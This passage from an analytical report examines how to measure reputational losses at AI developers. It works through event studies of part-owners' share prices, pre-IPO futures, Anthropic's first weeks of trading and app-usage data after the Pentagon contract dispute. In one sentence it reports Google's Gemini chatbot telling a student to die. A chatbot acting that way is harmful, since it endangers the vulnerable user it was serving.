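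It is also unclear which public price to use as the standard. The company and its banks set the $83 offer price, and issuers commonly set this price a little low so that the shares rise when trading starts. *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) reported a first-day high of 34% above the offer price and a close of just over $97, on a day when the main US indexes fell to seven-month lows. On the same share count, a price of $97 values the company at about $1.75 trillion, but by 1 December its market value was about $1.4 trillion. Unless those figures count the shares differently, investors cut their estimate by a fifth in less than two weeks, so even an ideal private price could have differed from any one public price by that much.

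The perpetual futures came closest. On 10 November they implied a price of $98, within about 1% of the first day's close nine days later (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Pre-IPO Contract Implies $98 Share Price Above Offer Range*, 2026). *Pre-IPO Perpetuals Pass Anthropic Test* (Basar, 2026) presents them as a round-the-clock indication of demand. Such contracts were less accurate in June. On the morning of SpaceX's listing they traded at about $176, 17% above the $150 at which the shares opened after being offered at $135 (金融界, *AI抛售潮压不住市场热情！Anthropic(ANT.US)永续合约押注“上市即涨”，隐含估值约达1.7万亿美元*, 2026). Two listings are too few to establish how accurate these contracts are.

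For measuring reputational cost, though, the change in a price on the day of some news matters more than its level, and a contract that is always 17% too high would still give the right percentage change. The one example is from October, when Anthropic's third-quarter revenue became known and prediction markets, where people bet on future events, implied a fall of about 4% in the company's value (Mowshowitz 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). Mowshowitz thought the fall was small because traders already knew the company had been through a rough patch. The news concerned growth, not misconduct, but an analyst could measure the effect of a scandal in the same way. The method depends on a listing being close enough for traders to expect a real share price to settle their bets. OpenAI's listing is due in the first half of 2027 at the earliest, and until it is near, a contract on OpenAI may mostly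 track what traders expect other traders to pay.

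## Stock prices of listed developers and of part-owners

A private developer has no daily share price, but some of its part-owners do. Microsoft and SoftBank both hold large stakes in OpenAI. If a scandal makes OpenAI less valuable, their stakes are worth less too, and their own shares should fall a little. An analyst can use that fall to estimate OpenAI's loss.

### The look-through calculation

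Let S be the value of the stake and M the part-owner's own market value. The look-through weight is

w = S / M

If the developer loses a fraction ℓ of its value, the stake loses ℓ × S. As long as nothing else about the part-owner changes, its shares fall by that amount divided by M:

expected fall in the part-owner = ℓ × S / M = w × ℓ

To estimate ℓ, the analyst measures the part-owner's abnormal fall and divides it by w. Dividing by a small number also magnifies the noise. If σ is the part-owner's daily noise, the minimum detectable effect, meaning the smallest loss at the developer that would pass the usual significance test on a single day, is

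ℓ(min) = 1.96 × σ / w

Microsoft held about 27% of OpenAI after the October 2025 restructuring, and later funding rounds have diluted that. If it now holds a quarter, the stake is worth about $312 billion at OpenAI's latest valuation of $1.25 trillion. If Microsoft is worth $3.5 trillion (a round number for illustration), then w, the stake's share of Microsoft's value, is 8.9%, and a scandal that cut OpenAI's value by 10% would lower Microsoft's shares by 0.9%. Microsoft's shares have daily noise of 1.2%, so they move by more than 0.9% on nearly half of ordinary days.

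The minimum detectable effect on a single day is 1.96 × 1.2% / 8.9%, or about 26%, which is a loss of some $330 billion at OpenAI. The average company in the accounting-fraud study by Karpoff and colleagues lost 25% on the first public sign of trouble, so a scandal of that severity at OpenAI would fall just short of the threshold. Over the usual two-day window, the threshold rises to 37%. A true loss exactly at the threshold would be detected only half the time. For a four-in-five chance of detection on a single day, the loss would have to be about 38%.

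### Comparing the part-owners

A part-owner's share price is a more useful measure when its stake in the developer makes up more of its market value, provided the price is not much noisier. The stakes, market values and noise levels below are rounded assumptions that show the orders of magnitude.

| Part-owner | Developer | Stake ($ billion) | Market value ($ billion) | Weight | Daily noise | Minimum detectable effect |
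| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft | OpenAI | 312 | 3,500 | 9% | 1.2% | 26% |
| SoftBank | OpenAI | 160 | 200 | 80% | 3.5% | 9% |
| Amazon | Anthropic | 150 | 2,500 | 6% | 1.5% | 49% |
| A small early investor | Anthropic | 10 | 30 | 33% | 2.5% | 15% |

On these assumptions, SoftBank is about three times as sensitive as Microsoft. Combining the two estimates, with more weight on the less noisy one, only lowers the threshold from 8.6% to 8.2%.

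The SoftBank figure is probably too optimistic, because investment companies often trade for less than their assets are worth. Suppose SoftBank's assets minus its debts are worth $300 billion, its shares are worth $200 billion, and investors apply the same one-third discount to everything it owns. A $16 billion fall in the stake then lowers the value of its shares by only $10.7 billion. The correct weight is 160/300, or 53%, and the threshold rises to 13%. SoftBank's shares also trade in Tokyo, where the market is closed during American working hours, so news from a Californian afternoon affects the price the next morning, together with everything else that happened overnight.

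Amazon's stock price is hard to interpret because Amazon has backed two rivals. Forge's *Anthropic stock* lists Amazon among the investors in Anthropic's May 2026 funding round, and in February 2026 Amazon agreed to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI. If an OpenAI scandal reduced the value of a $50 billion stake by 10%, while customers switching to Anthropic raised the value of a $150 billion Anthropic stake by 5%, Amazon would have a net gain of $2.5 billion.

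When a company owns a small stake in a developer, outsiders often do not know the stake's size, and investors may overlook it. The video-call company Zoom invested $51 million in Anthropic in 2023. In January 2026 an analyst at the investment bank Baird estimated that the stake had grown to between $2 billion and $4 billion, and Zoom's shares rose by about 11% that day. Zoom was worth less than $30 billion, so the rise added roughly $3 billion to its value, about as much as the whole stake was estimated to be worth. Many investors had apparently valued the stake at almost nothing. Before that day, a scandal at Anthropic might not have moved Zoom's shares, whatever the formula predicted.

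Anthropic's listing lets analysts check the weights. If the formula is right, plotting a part-owner's daily abnormal returns against Anthropic's should give a line with a slope of about w. The analyst would first have to remove the effect of general AI news, which moves both companies' shares and would make the slope too steep. Ten daily returns are too few for Amazon, whose expected slope is 6%, because noise of about 7% a day in Anthropic's returns gives a 95% margin of error of plus or minus 13 percentage points. For the small investor in the table, the expected slope is 33% and the margin is 22 points, so ten returns might be enough to show a link.

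### Microsoft in November 2023

The removal of Sam Altman as OpenAI's chief executive was the hardest test of this method so far. According to press reports, Microsoft had a right to as much as 49% of the profits of OpenAI's commercial arm. That right was worth at most $42 billion at the $86 billion valuation in the staff share sale then under way. Microsoft was worth about $2.8 trillion, so the look-through weight was 1.5%. With noise of 1.2%, the minimum detectable effect was 156% of OpenAI's value. Even if OpenAI had lost all its value, the loss on the stake alone would not have caused a statistically significant fall in Microsoft's share price.

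| Date | News | Microsoft | S&P 500 | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Friday 17 November | Board removes Altman, half an hour before the close | −1.7% | +0.1% | −1.8% |
| Monday 20 November | Microsoft says it will hire Altman | +2.1% | +0.7% | +1.3% |
| Tuesday 21 November | Negotiations continue | −1.2% | −0.2% | −1.0% |
| Wednesday 22 November | First session after the deal for Altman's return | +1.3% | +0.4% | +0.9% |

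Friday's abnormal fall in Microsoft's market value was about $51 billion, more than its entire stake in OpenAI was worth. Some of the fall could be chance, since 1.8% is only one and a half times the daily noise. Some probably reflects Microsoft's business with OpenAI, whose models it sold through its cloud service and had built into its office software. Losing access to those models would have hurt Microsoft far beyond the value of its stake, and the look-through formula doesn't include that harm.

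Intraday prices would give a more precise measurement. If the noise is 1.2% over a trading day of thirteen half-hours, it is about 0.3% over each half-hour, and the minimum detectable effect drops to 43%, which is still a large loss but a possible one.

For Monday, the formula gives the absurd result that OpenAI's value rose 87% (an abnormal rise of 1.3% divided by 1.5%) on the day it came closest to collapse. Before the market opened, Microsoft had announced that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, would join it to lead a new research group. Microsoft had also promised jobs to staff who were threatening to leave OpenAI.

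Investors could therefore expect Microsoft to pick up much of whatever OpenAI lost. Let s be the share of OpenAI that Microsoft owned and k the fraction of OpenAI's lost value that Microsoft would capture by hiring its people. Then

change in Microsoft's value = (k − s) × OpenAI's loss

If Microsoft bears 49% of OpenAI's loss (s) and gains 60% of it (k), a $60 billion loss at OpenAI makes Microsoft $6.6 billion richer. If k equals s, Microsoft's share price does not move however much OpenAI loses. Nobody knows what value of k investors assumed that Monday, so the loss can't be estimated from the share price. Over the four days the differences add up to −0.6%, with noise of 2.4%. The same problem will recur with any part-owner that could also hire the developer's staff or that sells competing models, and Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet each fit both descriptions.

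### Google's Bard error

The most famous share-price loss attributed to an AI error is from February 2023. An advertisement for Google's newly announced chatbot, Bard, showed it crediting the James Webb Space Telescope with the first picture of a planet outside the solar system, although another telescope had taken one in 2004. Reuters reported the mistake on 8 February, and Alphabet's shares fell by 7.7% that day, reducing its market value by a little over $100 billion.

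People have since treated this as the cost of the error. Le Jeune, Liu and colleagues (2025) list it as the most significant case of financial loss in *RealHarm*, their collection of published chatbot failures, and write that the false information "contributed to" a fall of $100 billion. They did not run an event study, and they did not measure reputational loss in the other cases. They name reputational damage as the main harm in almost 90% of incidents, but they grade its severity partly by whether major international media covered it, which does not show how much money, if any, the bad publicity cost the company.

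The market's movement explains only a small part of Alphabet's fall. The S&P 500 dropped 1.1% that day, which leaves an abnormal return of about −6.6%, or $91 billion. This is clearly significant against daily noise of 2%, but at least three pieces of news could explain it. Microsoft had shown a version of Bing with a built-in chatbot the day before. Google held its own AI event in Paris on the 8th, which many viewers thought lacked substance. The third was the Bard error.

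The estimate also depends heavily on the window. Alphabet had an abnormal gain of 3.3% on 7 February and an abnormal loss of 3.5% on 9 February. Adding 7 February to the day of the report shrinks the loss to about $47 billion, while adding 9 February instead raises it to about $136 billion. By early April, Alphabet's shares were back at their earlier price, with the S&P 500 slightly lower. But the noise over two months is about 12%, so the recovery is weak evidence that the original fall was an overreaction.

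A comparison with Microsoft casts more doubt on the $100 billion figure. On 13 February the researcher Dmitri Brereton showed that Bing's launch demonstration had also contained errors, including false figures from a company's accounts. The press reported this the next day, when Microsoft's shares rose by 0.3% in a flat market. If a factual mistake in a demonstration were so costly, Microsoft's shares should have fallen too. Microsoft depended much less on search than Google, so the same mistake would have cost it less, but more likely investors were reassessing Google's lead in search. A loss from stronger competition is not a reputational cost, although the Bard error may have helped persuade people that the competition was serious.

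### SpaceX, Meta and Alphabet in 2026

SpaceX's share price is in some ways a better measure of reputational cost than Alphabet's was. SpaceX absorbed xAI in February 2026 at valuations of $250 billion for xAI and $1 trillion for SpaceX, so the AI business made up a fifth of the combined company. If that share still holds and the noise in SpaceX's share price is 3% a day, a single day's price change could reveal a loss of 29% or more at xAI. But SpaceX had no public share price in January 2026, when users of xAI's Grok were making large numbers of sexualised images of real people, and its shares can only show the effects of incidents since June.

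Meta and Alphabet do not publish separate values for their AI laboratories. If Meta's laboratory were a tenth of the company and its shares had noise of 1.5% a day, the threshold would again be 29%. An incident serious enough to make people leave Facebook or stop using Google's search engine could cost the company much more than the laboratory is worth, and would be easier to detect. An incident that damages only the chatbot's reputation will usually have too small an effect on the share price to detect.

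The incidents are hard to date. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) matched 1,901 AI incidents to the filings of listed companies. For 1,036 of them, the paper used the date the harm began. For the other 865, only the date in an incident database was available. Investors may have learned of an incident on a different date, and there is rarely an official announcement to use instead, because the companies themselves reported fewer than 2% of the incidents. In one case, from November 2024, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die. Later that month, the US Justice Department asked a court to make Google sell its Chrome browser, and Alphabet's shares fell by almost 5% in a day. An analyst who used a two-week window to allow for the uncertain date might have attributed that fall to the chatbot incident.

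### What the published event studies found

The largest body of comparable work concerns hacks and data leaks, which, like AI incidents, customers can blame on the company's carelessness. In *Reassessing the market impact of cyber incidents*, Maréchal, Celeny and colleagues filtered news headlines from 2012 to 2022 for cyber incidents at listed companies and found an average abnormal return of −0.89%. This was significant well beyond the 1% level with ordinary standard errors, as in most earlier research, but was no longer significant after two corrections.

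One correction allows for the fact that prices swing more widely than usual when important news arrives, so noise measured in quiet months is too low. The other allows for companies' returns moving together. If N companies each have noise σ, and the average correlation between them is ρ (rho), the noise of their average is

(σ / √N) × √(1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

If 100 companies each have noise of 3% and their returns are independent, the average has noise of 0.3%, and a fall of 0.89% is about three times that. If the correlation between their returns is only 0.05, the noise rises to 0.73%, and the same fall is well within what chance could produce. The best estimate is still −0.89%, but there is much less reason to think the true effect differs from zero.

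Two narrower groups did show losses: data breaches cost companies 1.3% of their value on average, or $1.9 billion, and health companies lost 5.2%. Ransomware attacks (in which criminals lock a company's files and demand payment) had no measurable effect. Maréchal and colleagues also split their cases by year, by company characteristics and by where the news first appeared, and with that many comparisons a few should look significant by chance. The breach result is still plausible, because a leak of personal data harms the company's own customers, and Armour and colleagues had reported much the same contrast between harm to customers and harm to the public. If that contrast carries over to AI, a leak of users' conversations should cost a developer more than a broken promise to test for dangerous abilities.

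Durongkadej, Hu and Wang (2024), in *How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?*, studied AI incidents at five US financial companies and found a much larger average loss of 21.04%, with a three-day loss of 0.13% across the financial industry. If the 21.04% figure is correct, an AI incident would be nearly as damaging as the first news of accounting fraud.

Five companies are too few to support that. An average loss of 21% could mean that all five lost 21%, or that four lost 2% and one lost 97%. If the five losses had a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, the 95% confidence interval would run from a loss of 46% to a gain of 4%, because with so few observations the margin of error is 2.78 standard errors instead of 1.96. The companies with incidents also had weaker cash flows and a higher risk of bankruptcy than others, so some of them may have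 been in trouble for reasons unrelated to AI.

Ceccarelli and Wang (2026), in *The Social Risks of Generative AI*, tested whether investors demand a higher return for the risk that AI will cause a scandal. They ranked US companies outside the technology sector by their environmental, social and governance (ESG) ratings from before the release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. From the day before the release to ten trading days after, the worst-rated fifth had an average abnormal return of −2.9% and the best-rated fifth +1.0%. The gap was wider among companies more exposed to AI, and ratings for privacy and data security mattered most. Changes in analysts' profit forecasts did not differ between the two groups, but the price of insurance against a share-price crash rose more for the badly rated companies. Ceccarelli and Wang conclude that investors began to demand a higher return for holding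 those companies' shares.

There are two reasons for caution. First, all the returns come from the same twelve trading days, the design that Cohn and colleagues found so prone to false positives. Second, on the day ChatGPT appeared, Jerome Powell, the chairman of the US central bank, signalled slower interest-rate rises, and the S&P 500 rose 3.1%. Ceccarelli and Wang compared companies within the same industry and allowed for other characteristics, but badly rated companies could still have reacted differently to the interest-rate news.

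The returns in the following two years are also too large to be mostly compensation for risk, which is how Ceccarelli and Wang interpret them. Among companies highly exposed to AI, the badly rated ones outperformed the well-rated ones by a cumulative 55% or so in 2023 and 2024. In Ceccarelli and Wang's model, a company's value is its expected cash flow divided by the return investors require. A 4% fall in price then corresponds to a rise in the required return from, say, 8% to 8.3% a year, which would add less than 1% over two years.

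They repeated the test on Altman's removal, which they treat as news about safety and governance, not about AI's productivity. Badly rated companies again did worse than well-rated ones, mainly where exposure to AI was high. If the removal was news only about safety and governance, investors took the crisis at OpenAI as a warning about AI users in general. But for five days it was also possible that the leading AI supplier would collapse, which is news about productivity. In either case, the test measures the effect on OpenAI's potential customers, not OpenAI's own losses.

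A scandal that investors partly expected also moves the price less. If they had already put its chance at q, the shares fall only by

(1 − q) × L

where L is the full loss. With q at 60%, a $10 billion loss appears as a $4 billion fall. This may explain a finding by Jiang and colleagues, which Allmendinger and colleagues cite, that share prices react less to AI incidents when the company had disclosed the risk beforehand. A developer with a long record of scandals could show small reactions to each new one because its price is permanently lower, and an event study would wrongly suggest that its reputation was safe.

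### Spillovers between rivals

Many event studies compare a company with its industry instead of the whole market, to filter out news that affects the whole industry. This works only if the event being studied doesn't affect the other companies in the industry index. *How 'Spillover' Effects Can Skew AI Securities Class Actions* (Johannesson, Wurgaft and Nguyen, 2026) describes two cases where it did. In July 2020 the chip maker Intel disclosed a long delay in its next manufacturing technology. Its shares fell sharply while those of its rival AMD rose, so an index containing AMD made Intel's loss look larger than it was. In June 2021 US regulators approved an Alzheimer's drug from Biogen, and shares in Eli Lilly, which was developing a similar drug, rose too. An index containing Lilly would have made Biogen's gain look smaller than it was.

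The size of the error is easy to work out. Suppose a developer truly loses a fraction L of its value, a rival with weight v in the index rises by g because of the same news, and the developer normally moves β times as much as the index. The index rises by v × g, so the analyst expects the developer to rise by β × v × g, and the estimated abnormal return is

−L − β × v × g

With L at 5%, β at 1.2, v at 25% and g at 4%, the estimate is −6.2%. If the scandal instead makes investors fear new regulation of the whole industry and the rival's stock falls by 4%, the estimate is −3.8%. The true loss is 5% in both cases. Frontier AI has so few large companies that v is bound to be high in any index of them. A safety scandal could easily send customers to rivals and make industry-wide regulation more likely in the same week.

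Leaving the other AI developers out of the index may not be enough to keep it free of spillovers. When Anthropic released a tool for legal work in February 2026, shares in the publishers Thomson Reuters, RELX and Wolters Kluwer fell. Johannesson and colleagues suggest dropping affected companies from the index, building a different index, using the broad market alone, or looking at prices within the day. They also suggest estimating what the index would have done without the news. Each method has a drawback. For example, the broad market is nearly free of spillovers, but using it alone leaves every other piece of AI news in the estimate. An analyst who gets similar answers from several of these methods can have more confidence in the result.

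A rise in a listed rival's share price could itself be evidence that a scandal hurt a private developer. If customers left OpenAI for Anthropic after a scandal, Anthropic's shares should rise. But a $20 billion shift in value from OpenAI to Anthropic would raise them by only about 1.4%, which is far too little to detect with data from Anthropic's first weeks of trading.

### Anthropic's first weeks of trading

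Some damage to Anthropic's reputation came slightly too early to measure with its new share price, because there was no earlier closing price for comparison. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that days before the listing a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab, and that more than 100 people protested outside the company's headquarters on the day of the listing.

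The first public decision that an event study could cover was a safety measure. On Monday 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that Amodei said no specific incident was behind the decision. The shares rose, although they should have fallen if investors thought that caution cost more than it was worth.

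| Session | Close | Change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 19 November | just over $97 | +17% from the $83 offer price |
| 20 and 23 November | about $87.60 | −10% over the two sessions |
| 24 November | $81.91 | −6.5% |
| 25 November | about $82.80 | +1.1% |
| 27 November | about $91.90 | +11.0% |
| 30 November | about $106.45 | +15.9% |

The closing prices marked "about" are calculated from the reported percentage changes. The first close comes from Stan, and the 24 November close comes from Faisal's *Anthropic Shares Sink Below $83 IPO Price* (2026). The last two percentage changes come from two EconoTimes articles, *Anthropic Stock Gains 10.98% as U.S. Indexes Rise Friday* (2026) and *Anthropic Shares Rise 15.86% as U.S. Stocks Finish Higher* (2026).

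The Nasdaq Composite rose by 1.45% on 30 November, so the abnormal return was about +14.4%, or $175 billion. The six sessions before the announcement give five daily changes for estimating the noise. The standard deviation of these changes is a little over 7% if the fall over 20 and 23 November was the same on both days, and higher otherwise. The abnormal return is about twice the noise, which would just pass the usual test, but with five observations the threshold is 2.78 times, so the abnormal return would have had to exceed 20%. The 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of about $70 billion to a gain of about $420 billion.

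Those five days were also too eventful to be a good baseline. On 20 November, Anthropic announced Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics (The News International, *Anthropic's stock market debut overshadowed by AI's claim to solve maths mystery*, 2026). The shares then lost a tenth of their value in two sessions. On 24 November they dropped as low as $75.61 for no obvious reason. Tangermann's *Anthropic Stock Slumps Below IPO Price* (2026) mentions worries about an AI bubble and a scandal around the chief executive of Nvidia. A standard deviation calculated from these days mixes ordinary noise with the effects of large events, and there is no quieter period to use.

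Nolan reports that rumours circulated the weekend before the announcement that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in using AI to defeat encryption. The company had not confirmed this, and some experts thought it overblown. The rumours are another confounder, because investors could have taken them as a sign of technical strength and bought shares without trusting Anthropic more. The same is true if investors read the delay as confirmation that the next model was unusually powerful, or as a saving on computing costs.

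The timing of the gains also suggests that other factors contributed to the rise. According to 每日经济新闻's *Anthropic股价上涨8.85% 重回100美元/股上方* (2026), the shares were up 8.85% about ten minutes after the market opened. They gained a further 6.4% by the close. Investors who had read Amodei's essay before the opening could have acted on it immediately, although a 4,000-word essay about a novel policy may take a while to digest. The shares had also risen 11% in the previous session, when nobody outside the company was supposed to know about the delay.

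Comparison with other AI companies does not reliably isolate the effect of Anthropic's own news. *Anthropic Just Rallied 34% in a Week* (Moadel, 2026) reports that CoreWeave and Nebius gained 23% and 18% over the week to 2 December. Subtracting their average from Anthropic's 34% leaves about 13 percentage points. But both companies sell computing power to AI developers, so some of their gains may be spillovers from Anthropic's news, and subtracting them would then remove part of the effect.

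The small number of tradable shares adds to the noise. Anthropic's market value of $1.32 trillion at a price of about $100 implies 13.2 billion issued shares. It sold about 980 million of them at first and 1.127 billion in the end, so only 7% to 9% of the company was in public hands, worth about $100 billion before the announcement. A $5 billion purchase would be 0.4% of the company but 5% of the shares that could easily be traded. Selling short was also difficult, because it requires borrowing shares and few holders had any to lend. Pessimists can use options instead, and Inquisitr's *Anthropic shares drop below $83 IPO price in 13% sell-off* (2026) reports that almost 500,000 options contracts had changed hands by noon on 24 November.

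The share count also explains the apparent fall in Anthropic's value from $1.75 trillion at the first close to $1.4 trillion on 1 December. The first figure is fully diluted, while the second counts only the 13.2 billion issued shares. The share price rose over that period.

Large moves without news continued in December. On the morning of 2 December the shares climbed 5.7% in fifty minutes. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic Surges 5.7% Intraday, Outpacing Its Own Supply Chain* (2026) lists only one recent item, a law firm's notice about Nvidia. By early afternoon the shares were below the previous day's close.

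Anthropic's share price should become more useful as trading settles down. If daily noise falls to 3%, the minimum detectable effect will be about 6%, or some $80 billion at a market value of $1.4 trillion. That is much better than the 26% for OpenAI measured through Microsoft's share price, but a scandal that cost Anthropic tens of billions of dollars could still be too small to detect. Moadel reports that many existing holders are barred from selling for 180 days, until around 18 May 2027. The first full 120-day estimation window will end at almost the same time, so it will show how the price moved when few shares could be traded, just before many more come onto the market.

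## Consumer app use, subscriptions and ratings

Estimates of app use can show much smaller changes than share prices can. Within days of a scandal, research firms publish figures for how many people deleted a chatbot, how many opened it and how much they paid for it, whether or not the developer is publicly traded. But nearly all these figures come from statistical models, and most don't measure spending.

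### Where the estimates come from

Apple and Google tell each developer how many people download its app and how much they spend in it, but do not publish either number. Outsiders can see the stores' charts, ratings and reviews, and market data firms estimate downloads and spending.

Apptopia and Appfigures rely on companies that share their real figures. According to Apptopia's *How do you calculate your downloads and revenue estimates?*, more than 225,000 apps do this, and the firm also scans both stores every hour. Appfigures trains its models in much the same way. From these apps a model can learn how many downloads usually go with a given chart position. A simple version would be

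downloads = a × rank^(−b)

where the firm fits a and b to the apps whose downloads it knows. If b is 1, the top app gets twice as many downloads as the app in second place and twenty times as many as the app in twentieth. The real models use more data than this, but chart positions help least at the very top. Few apps have been there to calibrate the model, and an app that is already first can't climb any higher if its downloads double again.

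Sensor Tower also uses a panel, which its *Responsibly Sourced Data* describes as millions of people who use the company's own apps and agree to share data from their phones. A panel can cover behaviour that app stores don't show, such as how often people open or delete an app. If 3 in every 1,000 panellists with ChatGPT delete it one day, the firm can assume that other users deleted it at about the same rate. That assumption could be wrong, because people who install one of Sensor Tower's apps may not be typical. Sensor Tower describes its figures as estimates that customers use for "directional analysis".

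Similarweb estimates visits to websites, including the chatbots' own. The marketing agency Salience points out that Similarweb's main report on AI leaves out desktop apps, API use and AI features inside other apps. Statcounter's measure is narrower, because it relies on code on more than a million websites that records when a visitor arrives by clicking a link in a chatbot. It doesn't count conversations in which the user clicks no links, however long they last.

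Different firms' estimates of a single app's revenue usually differ by 20–50%, according to *Rankings & Market Intelligence*, a glossary from the app company MWM. The glossary describes the direction of change as much more reliable.

### Which measures are close to income

| Measure | What it counts | Link to income |
| --- | --- | --- |
| In-app revenue | Payments through Apple's and Google's stores | Direct, but leaves out web subscriptions and business contracts |
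| Daily active users | People who open the app on a given day | Indirect, because most users pay nothing |
| Website visits | Visits to the chatbot's site | Indirect, for the same reason |
| Downloads | New installations | Possible future income |
| Uninstalls | Deletions from a phone | Weak, because deleting an app does not cancel a subscription |
| Referral share | Clicks from chatbots to other websites | Very weak |

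Free users now bring in some advertising revenue. Similarweb's *AI Search Stats 2026* (2026) reports that about 26% of ChatGPT's responses contain an advertisement. But free users also cost money to serve, so OpenAI loses much less money when a free user leaves than when a subscriber does.

In-app revenue is the best of these measures, but after a scandal, daily revenue tends to show a rival's gain long before it shows the loss at the company that had the scandal. New subscribers pay immediately, while a cancellation reduces revenue only when the next payment would have been due. Suppose a chatbot has 3 million subscribers who each pay $20 a month, on dates spread evenly through the month, so it takes in $2 million a day. If 30,000 people join on one day, that day's revenue rises by $600,000, or 30%. If 30,000 subscribers cancel instead, only about 1,000 of them had a payment due that day,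 so revenue falls by $20,000, or 1%.

### The Pentagon dispute

The most closely measured case so far is from February and March 2026. Anthropic had a $200 million contract with the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. The contract barred the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets with no human involved.

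Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) gives the dates from a later court opinion. In January the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, directed his department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept, and it refused on 26 February. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), Amodei wrote that the department had threatened to label the company a supply chain risk and to use emergency powers to force it to remove the safeguards. He called the threats contradictory because one treated Claude as a danger and the other as essential.

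On Friday 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced the supply chain label. Within hours OpenAI announced that it would put its models on the Pentagon's classified networks. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) listed Anthropic's two prohibitions and a third, on high-stakes automated decisions. But the contract allowed "all lawful purposes", and many people doubted that the prohibitions would hold. A US official said OpenAI had accepted a compromise that Anthropic had rejected, according to Engadget's *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Defense Department*. On Monday 2 March OpenAI added wording against deliberate surveillance of Americans. Altman conceded that the Friday announcement "looked opportunistic and sloppy", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Pentagon dispute bolsters Anthropic reputation*.

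It is debatable whether OpenAI broke a commitment. Its critics mainly complained that it had profited from a rival's refusal and taken on work it once avoided. The case is still useful because many customers suddenly had a reason to trust OpenAI less, and there were no fines or damages to subtract when estimating the reputational cost.

The dispute reduced the Pentagon's trust in Anthropic but had the opposite effect on consumers. In August a California judge ruled one version of the supply chain label illegal (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*), but in September a federal appeals court upheld a parallel version. In the majority's view, the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it doing military work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). By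 early October the Pentagon had stopped using Claude (정, 2026, *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*, citing the BBC). The lost income from that contract is a reputational cost in the ordinary sense, since a customer left over a lack of trust.

### Sensor Tower's daily figures

*ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026), published a few days after the deal, gives Sensor Tower's estimates for the United States. Each figure below is the change from the day before.

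| | Friday 27 February | Saturday 28 February | Sunday 1 March |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT uninstalls | – | +295% | – |
| ChatGPT downloads | +14% | −13% | −5% |
| ChatGPT daily users | – | −13% | −5% |
| Claude downloads | +37% | +51% | – |
| Claude daily users | +12% | +5% | +8% |
| Claude in-app revenue | +28% | +25% | – |

The press mostly led with the 295%. It means that nearly four times as many people deleted ChatGPT on Saturday as on Friday, but Sensor Tower did not publish the number for either day. Lee gives one more clue: from 28 February to 3 March, daily uninstalls averaged 200% above the previous 30 days, or three times the normal rate. If a fraction u of users deletes the app on a normal day, the extra deletions over those four days come to

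4 × 2 × u = 8u

OpenAI lost an extra 0.4% of its American app users if u is 0.05%, and an extra 4% if u is 0.5%. Both values are reasonable. ChatGPT had about 64 million app users in the US that May, according to a Similarweb estimate in Momentic's *Top AI Chatbots by Market Share November 2026* (2026), so the extra loss was between about 250,000 and 2.5 million people. Some of them will have reinstalled the app later or kept using the website.

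Many reports also misread Lee's statement that ChatGPT had "only averaged a 9% DoD uninstall rate" over the previous month, where DoD stands for "day over day". The 9% is the average daily change in the number of uninstalls, but Tech Newsday's *QuitGPT* (2026) calls it the app's typical uninstall rate, as though 9% of users normally delete the app each day. At that rate, only 6% of them would be left after a month. Even the correct reading is odd, because uninstalls that grew by 9% every day would be thirteen times as high after 30 days. The likely explanation is that uninstalls fluctuate widely. If they rise 52% one day and fall 34% the next, the average daily change is +9%, although the level ends up about where it started. Against swings of that size, a fourfold jump is still exceptional, but less so than comparing 295% with 9% suggests.

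Daily user numbers are more closely related to income, and they changed much less. They fell by 13% and then 5%, a combined 17% between Friday and Sunday. Some of this fall happens every week, because students and office workers use ChatGPT less at weekends. Lee's own weekly comparison shows daily users down by only 2%. If it compares that Sunday with the previous one, and the two Fridays were similar, daily users would have fallen by about 16% over an ordinary weekend, and the scandal would explain very little of the drop. But the post gives the comparison date as 23 February, which was a Monday, so it might mean the week beginning on that date or might compare a Sunday with a weekday.

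A better estimate would compare Saturday's change with the change on ordinary Saturdays:

excess fall = 1 − (Saturday / Friday) / (usual Saturday / usual Friday)

If daily users usually drop to 88% of Friday's level and this time dropped to 87%, the excess fall is 1.1%. Anyone who subscribes to Sensor Tower's data could make this calculation, but the published figures are not enough for it.

Sampling error also matters at this scale. Suppose 20,000 Americans in the panel have ChatGPT and 30% of them open it on a typical day. If each day is treated as a fresh sample, the number opening it has to differ by more than about 3% between two days to be statistically significant at the usual level. With 100,000 such panellists, the threshold is 1.3%. Following the same people would lower both thresholds, but a 2% fall is still near the limit of what a panel can establish. Larger panels also don't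 correct for panellists who are unrepresentative of the population.

The United States also attacked Iran that Saturday, which gave people a reason to spend the day on the news and may also have made a contract with the Pentagon look worse. ChatGPT's downloads had risen 14% on Friday, so by Sunday they were only about 6% below Thursday's level.

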